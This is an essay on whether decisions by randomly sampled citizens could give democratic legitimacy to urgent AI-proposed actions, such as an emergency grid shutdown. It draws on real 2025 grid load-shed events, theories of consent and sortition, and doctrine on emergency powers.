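# Random citizen sampling as a source of legitimacy for fast AI decisions

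## Fast AI decisions and the idea of asking a random sample

Random citizen sampling means choosing people by lot from a whole population and asking them to judge a public question on everyone's behalf. Governments already do this, but slowly. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*, which covers mostly wealthy democracies, counts 716 cases between 1979 and 2023 in which public authorities asked randomly chosen citizens to learn about an issue, discuss it and recommend a policy. These cases involved more than 80,000 citizens.

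Some writers want randomly chosen citizens to help govern artificial intelligence. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, imagined a global assembly that would agree on the limits of AI, with local assemblies writing the detailed policies. DemocracyNext's *AI governance*, a statement by an organisation that promotes such assemblies, presents deliberation as a way to "slow things down just enough" for decisions to gain legitimacy. Both proposals concern rules that citizens would have time to work out. The problem is much harder when an AI system proposes an action with grave consequences and someone has to allow or forbid it within minutes. No parliament can meet that fast, but a message could reach a few thousand randomly chosen phones. Even if such a poll worked, the answers might not give the action any democratic authority.

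### Actions that cannot wait

The clearest real cases come from electricity grids, although human operators made the decisions, not AI systems. On 26 April 2025 the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which manages the grid across 14 US states, saw voltage becoming unstable in north-west Louisiana and told the local utility to cut 140 megawatts immediately. About 30,000 customers lost power for roughly six hours. SPP (2025) defended the order as the lesser harm, saying that a cascade of failures could have cut about 2,000 megawatts and left hundreds of thousands of customers without power for longer.

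A month later something similar happened in New Orleans, and this time the companies published a timeline. On 25 May the regional grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), found that losing one more line could start a cascade. Reliability standards then require a remedy within 30 minutes. In *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), MISO told state regulators that such emergencies arise "with no public declarations". MISO dates its finding to 4:00 pm and its order to 4:21, so 21 of the 30 minutes had passed before the utility, Entergy, had an order to carry out.

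Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) describes what happened next and puts the order at 4:20. At 4:25 the operators called back to ask about rerouting power instead. Both companies had agreed on that plan three days earlier, but the operators learned that MISO's models now showed it would fail. They began cutting power at 4:33. By 4:39 they had shed only 75 of the 500 megawatts MISO wanted, so they dropped the standard procedure and started opening breakers on the high-voltage lines. The danger passed at 4:53. About 100,000 customers had lost power, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025).

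The operators dropped the procedure that protects vulnerable people. Entergy ranks its local lines every year by how much public safety depends on the customers they serve, so that critical customers lose power last. The operators had no time to use the ranking, so they picked lines by how much relief each would bring, how many megawatts it carried, and whether opening it would make the problem worse. They also could not try anything milder first. Entergy Louisiana's *May 25 Load Shed Event* (2025) notes that the deadline left too little time even to interrupt customers whose contracts allow it.

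Some emergencies unfold too fast for anyone to make a decision. In the blackout that struck Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the first big loss of generation in the final sequence came at 12:32:57, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. The trade outlet Enlit puts the peninsula's complete electrical separation from its neighbours at about 12:33:24. Automatic systems disconnected customers in those 27 seconds, but they could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage. At that speed, only automatic systems following preset rules can respond. Stock exchanges also use such systems to halt trading after a steep fall in prices. Consulting people, whether officials or citizens, is conceivable only when there are at least a few minutes to spare.

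AI systems seem most likely to make requests of this kind in computer security. *Assume Autonomy* (Ferguson, 2026) describes defensive systems that are gaining the power to act on their own as AI agents speed up attacks. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* offers customers a design for defence by AI agents under set controls. In *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the security expert Yagub Rahimov thinks defenders who rely on people may struggle to keep up, though he sees no reason to panic.

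Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks the premise is marketing. Writing as MalwareTech (2026), he points out in *Machine Speed is a lie* that attacks have spread automatically for decades, and argues that the defences which stop even the fastest of them need no AI. Microsoft sells AI defences, so its view of the need for them should carry somewhat less weight. But the history Hutchins describes also shows that self-spreading worms left no time for a committee to deliberate, even before AI. If he is right, better preparation would make last-minute shutdown requests rarer, but it would not give anyone more time to decide on them.

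The usual safeguard is a human official who has to approve the action, but that official may be able to check very little. In New Orleans, Entergy's own models did not show that a power cut was necessary, MISO's did, and there was not enough time to find out why they differed. The operators had to obey the order unless it was physically impossible or would breach safety or legal requirements. An official who receives an urgent request from an AI system would be in much the same position, able to approve or refuse it but hardly able to test the reasons for it.

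Authorization is an act by which people give someone the power to decide for them. In modern democracies it mostly takes the form of representative consent, in which citizens elect those who decide and can remove them. Grid operators are linked to voters through a long chain. Voters elect legislators, who pass a statute, under which regulators approve the reliability standards that operators apply. On 25 May, staff in Jackson, Mississippi, at the end of this chain, chose which Louisiana neighbourhoods would lose power. Davante Lewis, a member of Louisiana's utility commission, complained afterwards that the utilities had favoured industrial customers over households and smaller businesses. Whether or not he was right, his complaint was about who should bear a loss, and knowing how to run a grid doesn't give anyone a special claim to decide that.

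### The grid example

In a hypothetical case, an AI system that defends a power grid detects an intrusion spreading through the grid's control computers. To contain it, the system asks to cut power to a district of 400,000 people for six hours. It needs an answer within twelve minutes. The alarm has a one-in-five chance of being false, and some residents depend on medical devices at home.

The numbers are severe but plausible. The cut in north-west Louisiana lasted about six hours. The New Orleans operators, who were professionals and already had the grid on their screens, took more than twelve minutes to disconnect the first customer after receiving their order.

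Part of the decision is arithmetic. Let *H* be the harm that the power cut does, which the district suffers whether the alarm is true or false. Let *L* be the harm that a real intrusion would do if nobody acted, and assume that the cut would certainly stop it. Cutting the power then does less harm on average than waiting if

0.8 × *L* > *H*,

that is, if the intrusion would do more than 1.25 times as much harm as the cut. Engineers and AI systems can estimate how many people each course would affect. Someone still has to decide how the death of a patient whose ventilator battery runs out compares with a day without water or heating for a whole region, and whether it is acceptable to put one district at risk for the sake of others. Better forecasts would not settle either question.

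### What counts as asking the public

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lot. Classical Athens filled most of its public offices this way, drawing from citizens who volunteered. Modern organisers usually combine the lottery with quotas, as the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia explains in Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. For Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households, got 1,727 volunteers, and drew 110 members who matched the population on seven criteria, including age, region and views on climate change. The invitations and the final draw were therefore random, but the people invited chose whether to volunteer.

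A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen by lot and usually balanced to mirror the population, that deliberates on a public question. According to Farrell, Curato and colleagues (2019) in *Deliberative Mini-Publics*, the members must be as representative as possible and must reach their conclusions after receiving information and discussing it openly.

The citizens' assembly, the most elaborate kind of mini-public, meets over weeks or months and issues recommendations. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, written for the OECD, examines six assemblies. On average, they had 90 members and met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks. The best-known citizens' assembly is the Irish one of 2016 to 2018, whose recommendation on abortion led to a referendum and a change in the constitution.

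A Deliberative Poll is shorter and closer to survey research. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised it in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers first survey a random sample, then invite its members to spend a weekend together. The participants get balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original questions again, and researchers usually compare them with a control group. Opinions can change a lot, as in South Korea in 2011, when support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent.

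An ordinary opinion poll would have produced only the 43 per cent figure. A poll records what people think when asked, however little they have thought about it, and respondents do not have to defend their answers to one another. A mini-public is meant to produce a considered view and the reasons for it.

The difference matters for the grid example because a twelve-minute vote is much more like a poll than a mini-public. Farrell and colleagues allow that deliberation on a simple matter might take as little as one day, but cutting power to 400,000 people is not a simple matter. The record of citizens' assemblies therefore doesn't support instant voting unless the voters learned about the issue and discussed it beforehand.

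### The right to decide, and being thought to have it

Normative legitimacy is the right to decide for others, and perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that someone has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) illustrates the second, descriptive sense with the sociologist Max Weber's view that a regime is legitimate when its people have a certain faith in it. Surveys can measure that faith but cannot show that it is deserved, because people can be wrong about whether a ruler has the right to rule.

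Both are distinct from the quality of the decision. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, and a single decision can similarly be legitimate and still turn out badly. Suppose a sample of citizens approves the power cut, the alarm turns out to be false, and the district spends six hours without power for nothing. If the citizens had the right to decide, the false alarm doesn't change that, and their judgement may even have been sound given a four-in-five chance of a real attack. Now suppose an engineer cuts the power against orders, the attack is real, and the region is saved. The engineer still had no right to cut the power, even though the public may cheer.

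Philosophers disagree about how far legitimacy depends on deciding well. Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow it than when they judge for themselves. On that account, a body that kept deciding badly would lose its claim to obedience, but one false alarm would prove very little, because the general record is what counts. Others ground legitimacy mainly in the fairness of the procedure.

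### Before, during or after

Sampled citizens could help write an advance mandate, a set of rules fixed before an emergency that defines which actions are allowed and under what conditions. The assemblies that Landemore and colleagues and DemocracyNext have in mind come closest to this. Citizens could take months over the mandate, hear from doctors and engineers, and decide, say, that no AI system may black out a district until someone has warned the patients who rely on electrical equipment. Operators also have to be able to carry out the mandate as fast as the emergency requires. Entergy had ranked its lines in advance and practised power cuts twice a year, but the ranking still failed on the day because following it took too long.

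A panel drawn by lot could also act afterwards, in a retrospective review of whether an action kept to its mandate and was justified. After the New Orleans power cut, elected politicians and the power company, Entergy, did the reviewing. The city council questioned MISO nine days later, the state commission took up the matter on 18 June, and Entergy published its own review in August. A panel could examine the same evidence over the same weeks. It could press for changes to the rules before the next emergency, though it could not undo the outage.

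The third possibility is a live vote, in which sampled citizens approve or refuse an action while it is pending. The system might contact people unfamiliar with the subject on the spot, or it might use an on-call panel that has been drawn by lot and briefed in advance. A live vote is the only option that lets citizens stop a particular power cut that the rules would otherwise permit, and the only one that has to fit into the twelve minutes.

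It also depends on choices that have to be made before an emergency. Someone has to decide how large a majority is enough, what happens if too few people reply, and whether to draw the sample from the 400,000 people who would lose power or from everyone the grid serves, two groups with very different things to lose.

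## Philosophical arguments over whether a random sample can authorize

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the classic argument for government by consent. Locke reasoned that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political authority without agreeing to it. Once people have agreed to form a community, its majority can bind everyone, because a community that needed unanimity could hardly act. He therefore held that a government may tax people only with the consent of the majority, given either directly or through representatives they have chosen.

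Hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to obey a government. Locke answered that people consent tacitly, for instance by owning land in a country or just by travelling on its roads. David Hume objected in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship while asleep doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying aboard, since his only way out is to jump into the sea. Representative consent avoids some of this difficulty because it rests on votes that citizens actually cast every few years. People who voted for the losing side still have to obey, but they can vote again at the next election.

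### Authorization, accountability and likeness

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that people mean several things when they call someone a representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out her scheme, three parts of which bear on sampling. Authorization is how a representative gets the position, for instance by winning an election. Accountability is the power of the represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, usually at the next election. Likeness, which Pitkin called descriptive representation, is how closely the representative resembles the represented in appearance, interests or experience.

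The members of a good random sample have roughly the public's mix of ages, incomes and opinions, but resembling the public does not alone give them a right to decide for it. A neighbour may resemble a homeowner in every respect and still have no right to sell the house. The people outside the sample have not agreed to let its members decide for them, and they cannot punish the members afterwards, because the members return to their ordinary lives and never stand for election.

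The political theorist Jane Mansbridge notes that accountability can also mean giving reasons for one's decisions, which a citizens' assembly does when it publishes a report but someone who taps "approve" on a phone does not. Some theorists also treat a lottery as a method of authorization. A lottery can determine who fills an office, as an examination can, but someone must already have decided that the office should exist and how much power it has.

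### The case for choosing by lot

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero made the best-known modern case for replacing elections with lotteries. His article "Against Elections" (opening reproduced in Equality by Lot, 2014) presents a system of lawmakers chosen by lot as both legitimate and better than electoral democracy. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) describes his design as a set of legislatures of about 300 members, each handling a single issue, such as agriculture or tax. Members would serve for three years, with a third replaced each year, and would question experts before legislating. Guerrero's 2024 book proposes 20 legislatures of 450 members each, according to Greene's review, *Lottocracy* (2026).

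Guerrero's main complaint about elections is that rich and powerful interests gain control of politicians, which he calls capture. Voters cannot follow every complicated issue, so they often cannot tell whom their representatives are serving. Anyone who wants favours also has much more to gain from influencing a politician with a long career ahead than from influencing a randomly chosen citizen who has one vote among 300, in one policy area, for three years. A live vote would make bribery harder still, because a computer would select people a minute before they vote, leaving no time to bribe them.

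But money and power can also influence what the members hear. Slater reports the philosopher Lachlan Umbers's objection that wealthy interests would fund favourable research by the experts who advise the members. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* adds that an industry could flood a legislature with proposals that distract from stricter regulation. This worry is much more serious in the grid example, where the AI system requesting permission also supplies the facts. The sampled citizens have no time to hear from anyone else, so whoever writes the message on their phones could influence them more than lobbyists influence a parliament.

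The second argument for sortition is about equality. Stone, in *Equality, Democracy, and the Right to Vote*, holds that a lottery is the right way to distribute a scarce good when everyone has an equal claim to it. Places on an on-call panel fit that description well, because only a limited number of people can be briefed and on duty at any hour, and no citizen has a better claim to a place than another. Elections favour the charismatic and the ambitious. Greene reports that Guerrero puts the lifetime chance of serving at roughly 12 per cent, which he considers more meaningful than a tiny chance of swinging an election. That figure presumably includes many state and local bodies, since the federal legislatures would take only 3,000 new members a year from the whole United States.

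A panel's likeness to the public also has practical value. According to Boston Review, white Americans hold 74 per cent of the seats in Congress but make up 58 per cent of the population, and the median member's net worth is more than twelve times the median household's. A panel chosen by lot is more likely to include someone who has looked after a relative on a ventilator.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that representation is democratic when everyone has an equal chance to become a representative, which lotteries and frequent rotation can provide and elections do not. She also expects assemblies chosen this way to decide well. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises her view as being that people who think in different ways and deliberate together can outperform individual experts, no matter how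 able.

Wisdom of Crowds' *What if we fired all the politicians* describes a debate in which the writer Osita Nwanevu challenged Landemore on this. She thought informed groups could resolve most disputes, even moral ones such as euthanasia. Nwanevu replied that many of the deepest conflicts are about values, and that no expert testimony will settle whether a state may execute people. The grid example involves such a conflict, between the lives of a few patients and the welfare of a region. Landemore's argument also depends on members talking to one another, so it supports a live vote only if the voters have already done so.

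### Deferring to people who may disagree

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks that giving mini-publics the power to decide would make democracies less democratic. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) objects mainly to a form of "blind deference" she calls political blindness, which means deferring to people without any reason to expect that they would decide as one would oneself after thinking the matter through. She distinguishes this from deferring without any reason at all and from deferring without knowing anything about the issue. For example, a voter who knows nothing about tariffs but backs a party that shares her values is not politically blind, whereas one who picks a candidate by tossing a coin is.

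Supporters of mini-publics usually argue that the members are people like us. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory*, replies that this holds for the public as a whole but not for many individual citizens. If a sample reflects a divided country, some of its members share a given citizen's values and others oppose them. Someone who trusts Planned Parenthood on reproductive health cannot also trust the Pro-Life Action League. Such a person therefore has no reason to trust the sample's majority until she knows which side holds it.

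Lafont also finds a tension between the two things people admire in mini-publics. The lottery makes the group representative of the public, and deliberation filters out ignorance and prejudice. But if deliberation changes the members' minds, they no longer think as the public does, so they cannot claim to speak for it. Lafont calls such bodies potential "usurpers". Designers of a live vote would face the same choice between a briefed on-call panel, which might judge well but would have moved away from public opinion, and people contacted without warning, who would reflect both the public's opinion and its ignorance.

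In a good reply, the philosopher Robert Goodin imagines a citizen who accepts a mathematical result by Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor, that under certain conditions majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting their way. Lafont agrees that this citizen would not be deferring blindly. The same reasoning applies to samples. If 70 per cent of the public would approve a power cut, a large random sample will almost certainly approve it too, and a citizen who knows nothing about her own likely view has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing with the result, compared with 50 per cent if a coin toss decided.

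This answers Lafont for citizens who expect to be in the majority about as often as anyone else, but it does little for people who can predict that they will lose. Lafont adds that citizens care less about how often they win than about what is at stake when they lose, and a resident whose ventilator is about to stop has an unusually large stake. She also denies that any majority, whether of a sample or of the whole electorate, can legitimately settle questions of fundamental rights.

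Her argument is also less decisive against a mini-public in an emergency than against Guerrero's legislatures. She compares a mini-public with citizens who debate the matter and change each other's minds, which isn't possible in twelve minutes. The realistic alternatives to a mini-public are an official or a preset rule, and most citizens have little idea how a grid operator would weigh their interests. But the wider public can debate the rules beforehand, so her objection is a reason not to leave the important choices until the emergency.

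### Equal chances and equal power

Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, argues that political equality does not fundamentally require equal chances of holding power, so the equal chances a lottery provides are weak evidence that it treats citizens as equals. An example in Boston Review imagines a state that draws lots among all its 18-year-olds and lets the winners govern for life. Everyone would have had the same chance, but almost everyone would then spend a lifetime without power. Even under Guerrero's three-year terms, about 99.997 per cent of citizens would have no direct influence on policy at any given time, whereas voters in an election at least choose between parties with different programmes.

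Defenders of sortition answer that elections create inequalities too. *Democratic equality and the elected avatars of the people* argues that when one person stands in politically for many others, representative and constituent no longer have equal standing, and that deliberative mini-publics avoid this. Umbers (2018), in *Against Lottocracy*, argues that lotteries necessarily create objectionable inequalities in a way that democracies do not. Umbers's argument seems stronger for lawmaking, because elected legislators who want to keep their seats must keep seeking the support of people who don't hold one. This advantage is smaller for power cuts, because few elections are decided by how grid operators rank their lines.

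Juries are an obvious precedent for letting a few randomly chosen people make grave decisions. Umbers thinks they are a poor guide to politics, because legislators decide the rules everyone will live under, while jurors only apply those rules to a case. In Umbers's view, citizens are entitled to influence the rules, including those for criminal trials, but have no similar claim over each verdict. A theorist in Equality by Lot's *On the legitimacy of citizen assemblies* struggles to accept decisions by a body outside his control, but accepts juries because their verdicts do not bind the whole population and jurors have no personal stake in them.

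A live vote could fall on either side of Umbers's distinction between applying a rule and making one. Suppose an advance mandate permits a power cut only if the attack is probably real, no milder measure would work, and crews have warned patients at home. A panel that checks those conditions is doing something close to a jury's work. If the mandate merely requires the panel to approve whatever seems best, the panel has to make the rule itself by deciding how much a patient's life counts against a region's water supply.

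Guerrero has a thought experiment that seems well suited to emergencies. After a plane crash, the few uninjured passengers find themselves responsible for everyone else. Nobody chose them, but they should plainly use their judgement for the group. They have to act because there is nobody else to do it. The grid example, however, already has operators whose authority comes, through a long chain, from elected legislators. If a sample is to overrule or replace them, someone has to explain where it got that power.

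### Landru and the missing authorization

Slater thinks the debate about good results has overlooked authorization. He imagines that researchers build an AI system called Landru, named after a computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*. Landru gathers data on what the whole population wants and proposes policies that people generally consider far better than those of politicians. Politicians begin to adopt its proposals unchanged, until one departs from its advice, with bad consequences. The public then votes in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically, and Landru makes all policy from then on.

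If responsiveness to the public and good government were all that mattered, a society able to build Landru ought to use it. Landru could even outdo Guerrero's legislatures, whose members would need a lot of time and effort to learn enough about their policy area. Slater concludes that something else must matter. He acknowledges that Guerrero never said those two qualities were all that counted, so the example does not refute Guerrero. But it does show that a policy can be excellent and wanted by the public without the public having authorized it.

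Slater illustrates what is missing with the example of an office assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can fairly feel wronged, even if she would have placed the same order herself the following week. If she had told the assistant to make such decisions, she would not have been wronged, but she may still feel that something is missing because she did not make the decision herself. Slater thinks the same is true of a people, because a self-governing public must be responsible for the shape of its common life, and it cannot be responsible for decisions that others make while it looks on.

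Slater draws two requirements from this. The public has to authorize things regularly, since nobody becomes self-governing through a single act. It also has to understand, at least in outline, what it is authorizing and why. An AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow therefore cannot get the public's authorization for its policies, however good they are. Slater doesn't require every citizen to be able to follow the explanation, because those who can may explain it to the rest.

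For a power cut, the explanation would have to cover why the system classified the intrusion as real and why cutting off this district would contain it. The New Orleans operators could not work out in time why two companies' models disagreed, and sampled citizens would know far less than those operators. Slater's remedy for lawmaking by lot is a vote by the whole public to ratify the result. A vote on a power cut could take place only after the cut, too late to prevent it.

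But requiring an explanation of every emergency decision before anyone acts on it would be unreasonable. Patients let surgeons operate without understanding each step. Rost points out that legislatures delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. Even Slater accepts that in some contexts the public need only indicate a general direction. The public could therefore study and approve the reasons for a rule months in advance, and check the system's record against it, even if nobody outside the control room can follow what happens during a particular alarm.

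### From "they would approve" to "they agreed"

Suppose the AI system in the grid example polls 1,000 randomly chosen residents of the district, and 700 approve the power cut. To conclude that the district has consented, the system's designers would need to take two steps. The first is to infer that about 70 per cent of all residents would have approved if asked, which is statistically sound if the sample is good enough. The second is to treat what people would have said as something they did say. No sample is large enough to justify this, because even if the system had polled every resident except one, it would still not have that person's consent.

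This inference conflates three kinds of consent, all of which appear in the assistant example. Consent is actual when the employer asks for the furniture, delegated when she has told the assistant to decide such things, and hypothetical when she would have agreed but nobody asked. In the district, 700 people have given actual consent, and only for themselves. The other 399,000 or so have given at most hypothetical consent, and the roughly 120,000 of them who would have refused have not given even that.

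The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. In his example, a man who does not know that his painting is valuable would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. The fact that he would have accepted $100 on Monday does not make it fair to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday. Dworkin was criticising John Rawls, who had asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Such thought experiments can still help to show that an arrangement is fair and may deserve people's consent, but not that people have consented to it. *Ensuring fair value*, for example, uses Rawls's ideas to defend choosing legislators by lot.

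Medicine offers the best case for relying on hypothetical consent. Doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim because the patient would want to live and cannot be asked. A grid emergency is similar in that there is no time to ask 400,000 people. It differs in that the doctor relies on what this particular patient would want, and must stop on learning that the patient had refused the treatment in advance. A poll gives evidence about a population but doesn't identify which residents would refuse. Those residents also cannot opt out, because the power cut affects everyone at once.

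A favourable poll can still be a good reason to act. If an operator already has the authority to cut the power but is unsure whether the public would accept the sacrifice, 700 approvals out of 1,000 are useful evidence. The poll helps the operator decide, but the operator's authority comes from another source.

### Whether an earlier vote could authorize the sample

A law might supply the missing authority. Suppose an elected legislature, or the voters in a referendum, decided that a randomly chosen panel may approve or refuse certain emergency power cuts. The panel's decision would then rest on delegated consent, as the assistant's does once the employer has handed over the task. Legislatures already delegate emergency powers to officials in this way. The earlier vote would authorize the panel, and the lottery would only pick its members. The same legislature could have given the power to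 an engineer or a judge. It might have good reasons to prefer a panel, which is harder to bribe and more like the public, but the panel's authority would still come from the vote.

Locke held that legislators' power is delegated by the people and that they may not hand lawmaking to anyone else. A law that gives decisions to a randomly chosen panel does not break this rule if the panel only applies conditions the legislature has already fixed, but it might if the panel can decide as it likes.

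Lafont goes further and denies that prior consent keeps deference from being blind. Mansbridge suggested that citizens do not defer blindly if they authorize a body and can later withdraw that authorization. Lafont answers that citizens could then appoint a dictator, keep the right to dismiss him, and call the result a democracy. The Landru case raises the same problem for any appeal to a referendum, since the public voted Landru in and Slater still finds its society deficient.

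But both examples involve handing over everything. A law that covers a few kinds of power cut, limits how long they last and specifies which people operators must protect leaves much less to trust. Citizens can read it and judge whether it fits their values before an emergency. Those who dislike it can campaign against it, challenge it in court and vote for politicians who promise to repeal it.

Slater also requires that the vote be repeated. He mentions a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, but declines to say how often would be enough. For a power over the grid that might be needed once a decade, a vote in each parliamentary term seems reasonable, since most voters would then have had a say in the version of the law under which they lose their electricity. An earlier vote can therefore give the panel the authorization it otherwise lacks, provided the law is narrow,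 people can understand and repeal it, and their representatives renew it. If the panel's members act outside the law, their only claim to authority is again their likeness to the public.

### The district and everyone else

These arguments leave open whom the panel should be drawn from. Suppose the grid serves 20 million people, 400,000 of whom (2 per cent) live in the district. A sample of 1,000 from the whole population would include about 20 district residents. If all 20 refused and everyone else approved, the cut would pass with 98 per cent support.

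People outside the district would risk nothing by approving. The harm of the cut, *H*, falls entirely on the district. For the population as a whole the cut is worthwhile if the harm of a real intrusion, *L*, is more than 1.25 times *H*. Now assume that an intrusion would hurt everyone equally. The district would then suffer only 2 per cent of *L*, so the cut serves its own interests only if

0.8 × 0.02 × *L* > *H*,

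that is, if the intrusion would do more than 62.5 times as much harm as the cut. Selfish voters outside the district would approve any cut, however little it achieved. Selfish voters inside it would refuse many cuts that would spare the region far greater harm. Real voters are less selfish than this. Umbers discusses evidence, collected by the philosopher Jason Brennan, that less informed voters tend to vote for what they think is good for society. But a panel's composition should not matter only when its members are saints, and these two electorates lean in opposite directions.

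Political theorists have two main answers to who should have a say in a decision. One is everyone it affects, and the other is everyone who has to obey it. Lafont treats these answers as complementary. In her view, justice requires rules for our dealings with everyone we cannot avoid affecting, and democracy requires that people who live under the rules can see themselves as having made them. She warns against using the first answer to exclude people who are less directly affected, because protecting basic rights concerns everyone.

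In the grid example, that points to different publics for different decisions. Everyone the grid serves is subject to the rules for emergency power cuts, and nobody knows before an emergency which district will be cut off next, so all of them should help make the rules. Once the system has selected a district, its residents have a special claim, because they alone will bear a certain loss for an uncertain benefit to others. Under the principle of subsidiarity, which Rost discusses, decisions belong at the lowest level that can handle them effectively, partly because communities have an interest in governing themselves. This supports the residents' claim up to a point, but a single district cannot effectively handle a threat to the whole region, and a district veto would let 400,000 people impose a much larger loss on more than 19 million.

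The rules could instead give the district its greater say through guarantees, such as compensation, a limit on how often the same neighbourhood has its power cut, and a duty to try other measures first. Votes would do little for the residents with most to lose. If 2,000 people in the district depend on medical devices at home, a sample of 1,000 residents would include about five of them, and the other 995 could outvote them as easily as the nation could. Those patients need a protection that no majority can waive when the decision is made and that operators can carry out within twelve minutes.

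## What emergency-powers doctrine requires of fast decisions

A law that lets someone black out a district within twelve minutes creates an emergency power, and constitutional lawyers have argued about such powers for centuries. Most of their examples are wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks, which last for weeks or years. But in those cases, as in the grid example, somebody says there is no time for debate, and everyone else has to decide beforehand how far to trust that claim.

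### Who may declare an emergency

In the Roman Republic, the person who declared an emergency could not be the one who gained power from it. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) describes how this worked. The Senate could propose that the two consuls, the republic's chief executives, appoint a dictator. They made the appointment together or drew lots to decide which one would make it, but no consul could appoint himself. The consuls therefore had good reason to resist the proposal unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, depended on the Senate for money, and could not start an offensive war. Rome named about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and by Ackerman's account none overstayed his term. When Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, the office shared little with the earlier one except its name.

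The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied Rome alongside modern Germany, France, Britain and the United States in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He believed democracies sometimes need concentrated power to survive, and set eleven conditions for using it. Several follow the Roman model. The person who will hold the power must not decide when it begins or ends, the law must provide from the start for the power to end, and the holder must answer for every action. Rossiter also wanted the people running an emergency government to represent every part of the citizenry that supports the constitution. He was probably thinking of something like Britain's wartime coalition, but a panel drawn by lot would meet that condition at least as well as most cabinets.

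The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, doubted that rules of this kind could hold. In *Political Theology* (1922), he wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," meaning that supreme power belongs to whoever can declare that the normal rules no longer apply. He argued that no law can control that decision because legislators cannot foresee what an emergency will look like.

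Schmitt's point is useful even if one rejects his politics. In the grid example, a thousand citizens may approve or refuse the power cut, but they vote only when the AI system contacts them. Somebody chose how suspicious the network traffic must look before the system raises an alarm. If the system's designers made that choice alone, they hold a good part of the emergency power, however the citizens vote.

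### Acting first and answering for it later

John Locke insisted that taxation requires consent, but he also let the executive act without consent. He defined this power, called prerogative, as the "Power of doing publick good without a Rule", and accepted that a ruler might even have to break the law. He reasoned that legislatures are not always in session and are too large and slow for some dangers. If a ruler misused the power, Locke thought the people had no court to appeal to and could only resist.

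*Chaos and Rules*, by the law professor Oren Gross (2003), starts from Locke but demands more of the official. Gross observes that constitutional arguments have seldom stopped a government in a crisis, and that emergency measures tend to become part of ordinary law. He would therefore keep the law strict and accept that officials will occasionally break it. An official who does so must admit it openly. The public, or its elected representatives, then decides whether to ratify the act or let the official face dismissal, lawsuits or prosecution.

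One of Gross's examples is George Little, an American naval captain during the hostilities with France around 1800. Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing *to* French ports. President Adams's orders also covered ships coming *from* them, and Little captured one of those, the *Flying Fish*. In 1804 the Supreme Court held him liable for damages, because a president's order cannot make an illegal seizure legal. Congress later reimbursed him. Little had risked that a court would rule against him and that nobody would cover the damages, and Gross thinks such risks make officials careful.

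Thomas Jefferson compared an official in this position to a guardian who makes a good but unauthorized purchase for a child and must later tell the grown child, "you may disavow me". The guardian resembles the assistant who buys office furniture without asking, but claims no authority and agrees to pay if the child objects.

Gross's argument counts against a live vote in one respect, since a vote could remove a grid operator's doubt about whether the public will forgive an emergency decision. According to Gross, that doubt discourages needless emergency action. He mentions that police who want to torture a suspect might first ask a judge for a warrant to head off later challenges, and the operator could use approval by a sample of citizens in the same way. An AI system could not take the guardian's place, because nobody can sue it or send it to prison. A human would have to accept the risk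 on its behalf.

Ackerman objects that lawlessness may escalate once officials treat it as a virtue. Leaders could whip up panic after an attack and rely on a frightened public to ratify whatever they did. This seems a serious problem for Gross, because the public judging the leaders has just been frightened itself. It is less serious for a six-hour power cut, since the review can wait until people have calmed down.

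### Votes that become harder to win

Ackerman proposes making emergencies legal but steadily harder to prolong. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, or two if it is not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 per cent of the votes, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent, so after six or seven months 21 legislators out of 100 could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

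Ackerman expects little from the first vote, because just after an attack a majority will almost certainly approve whatever the government asks. He sees no great harm in that, since the public needs reassurance. The real check comes later, when opponents who have already shown their patriotism can safely say no. A live vote by a sample of citizens would take place even earlier than Ackerman's first vote, when people know least and may be most afraid. If legislators with staff and briefings tend to say yes at that stage, sampled citizens may well do the same.

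Ackerman also worries about who controls the facts, because security services that have just failed to prevent an attack have strong reasons to hide their mistakes. He would give opposition parties a majority on oversight committees that have immediate access to all documents. When the emergency ends, an inquest with an opposition majority would publish its findings within a year.

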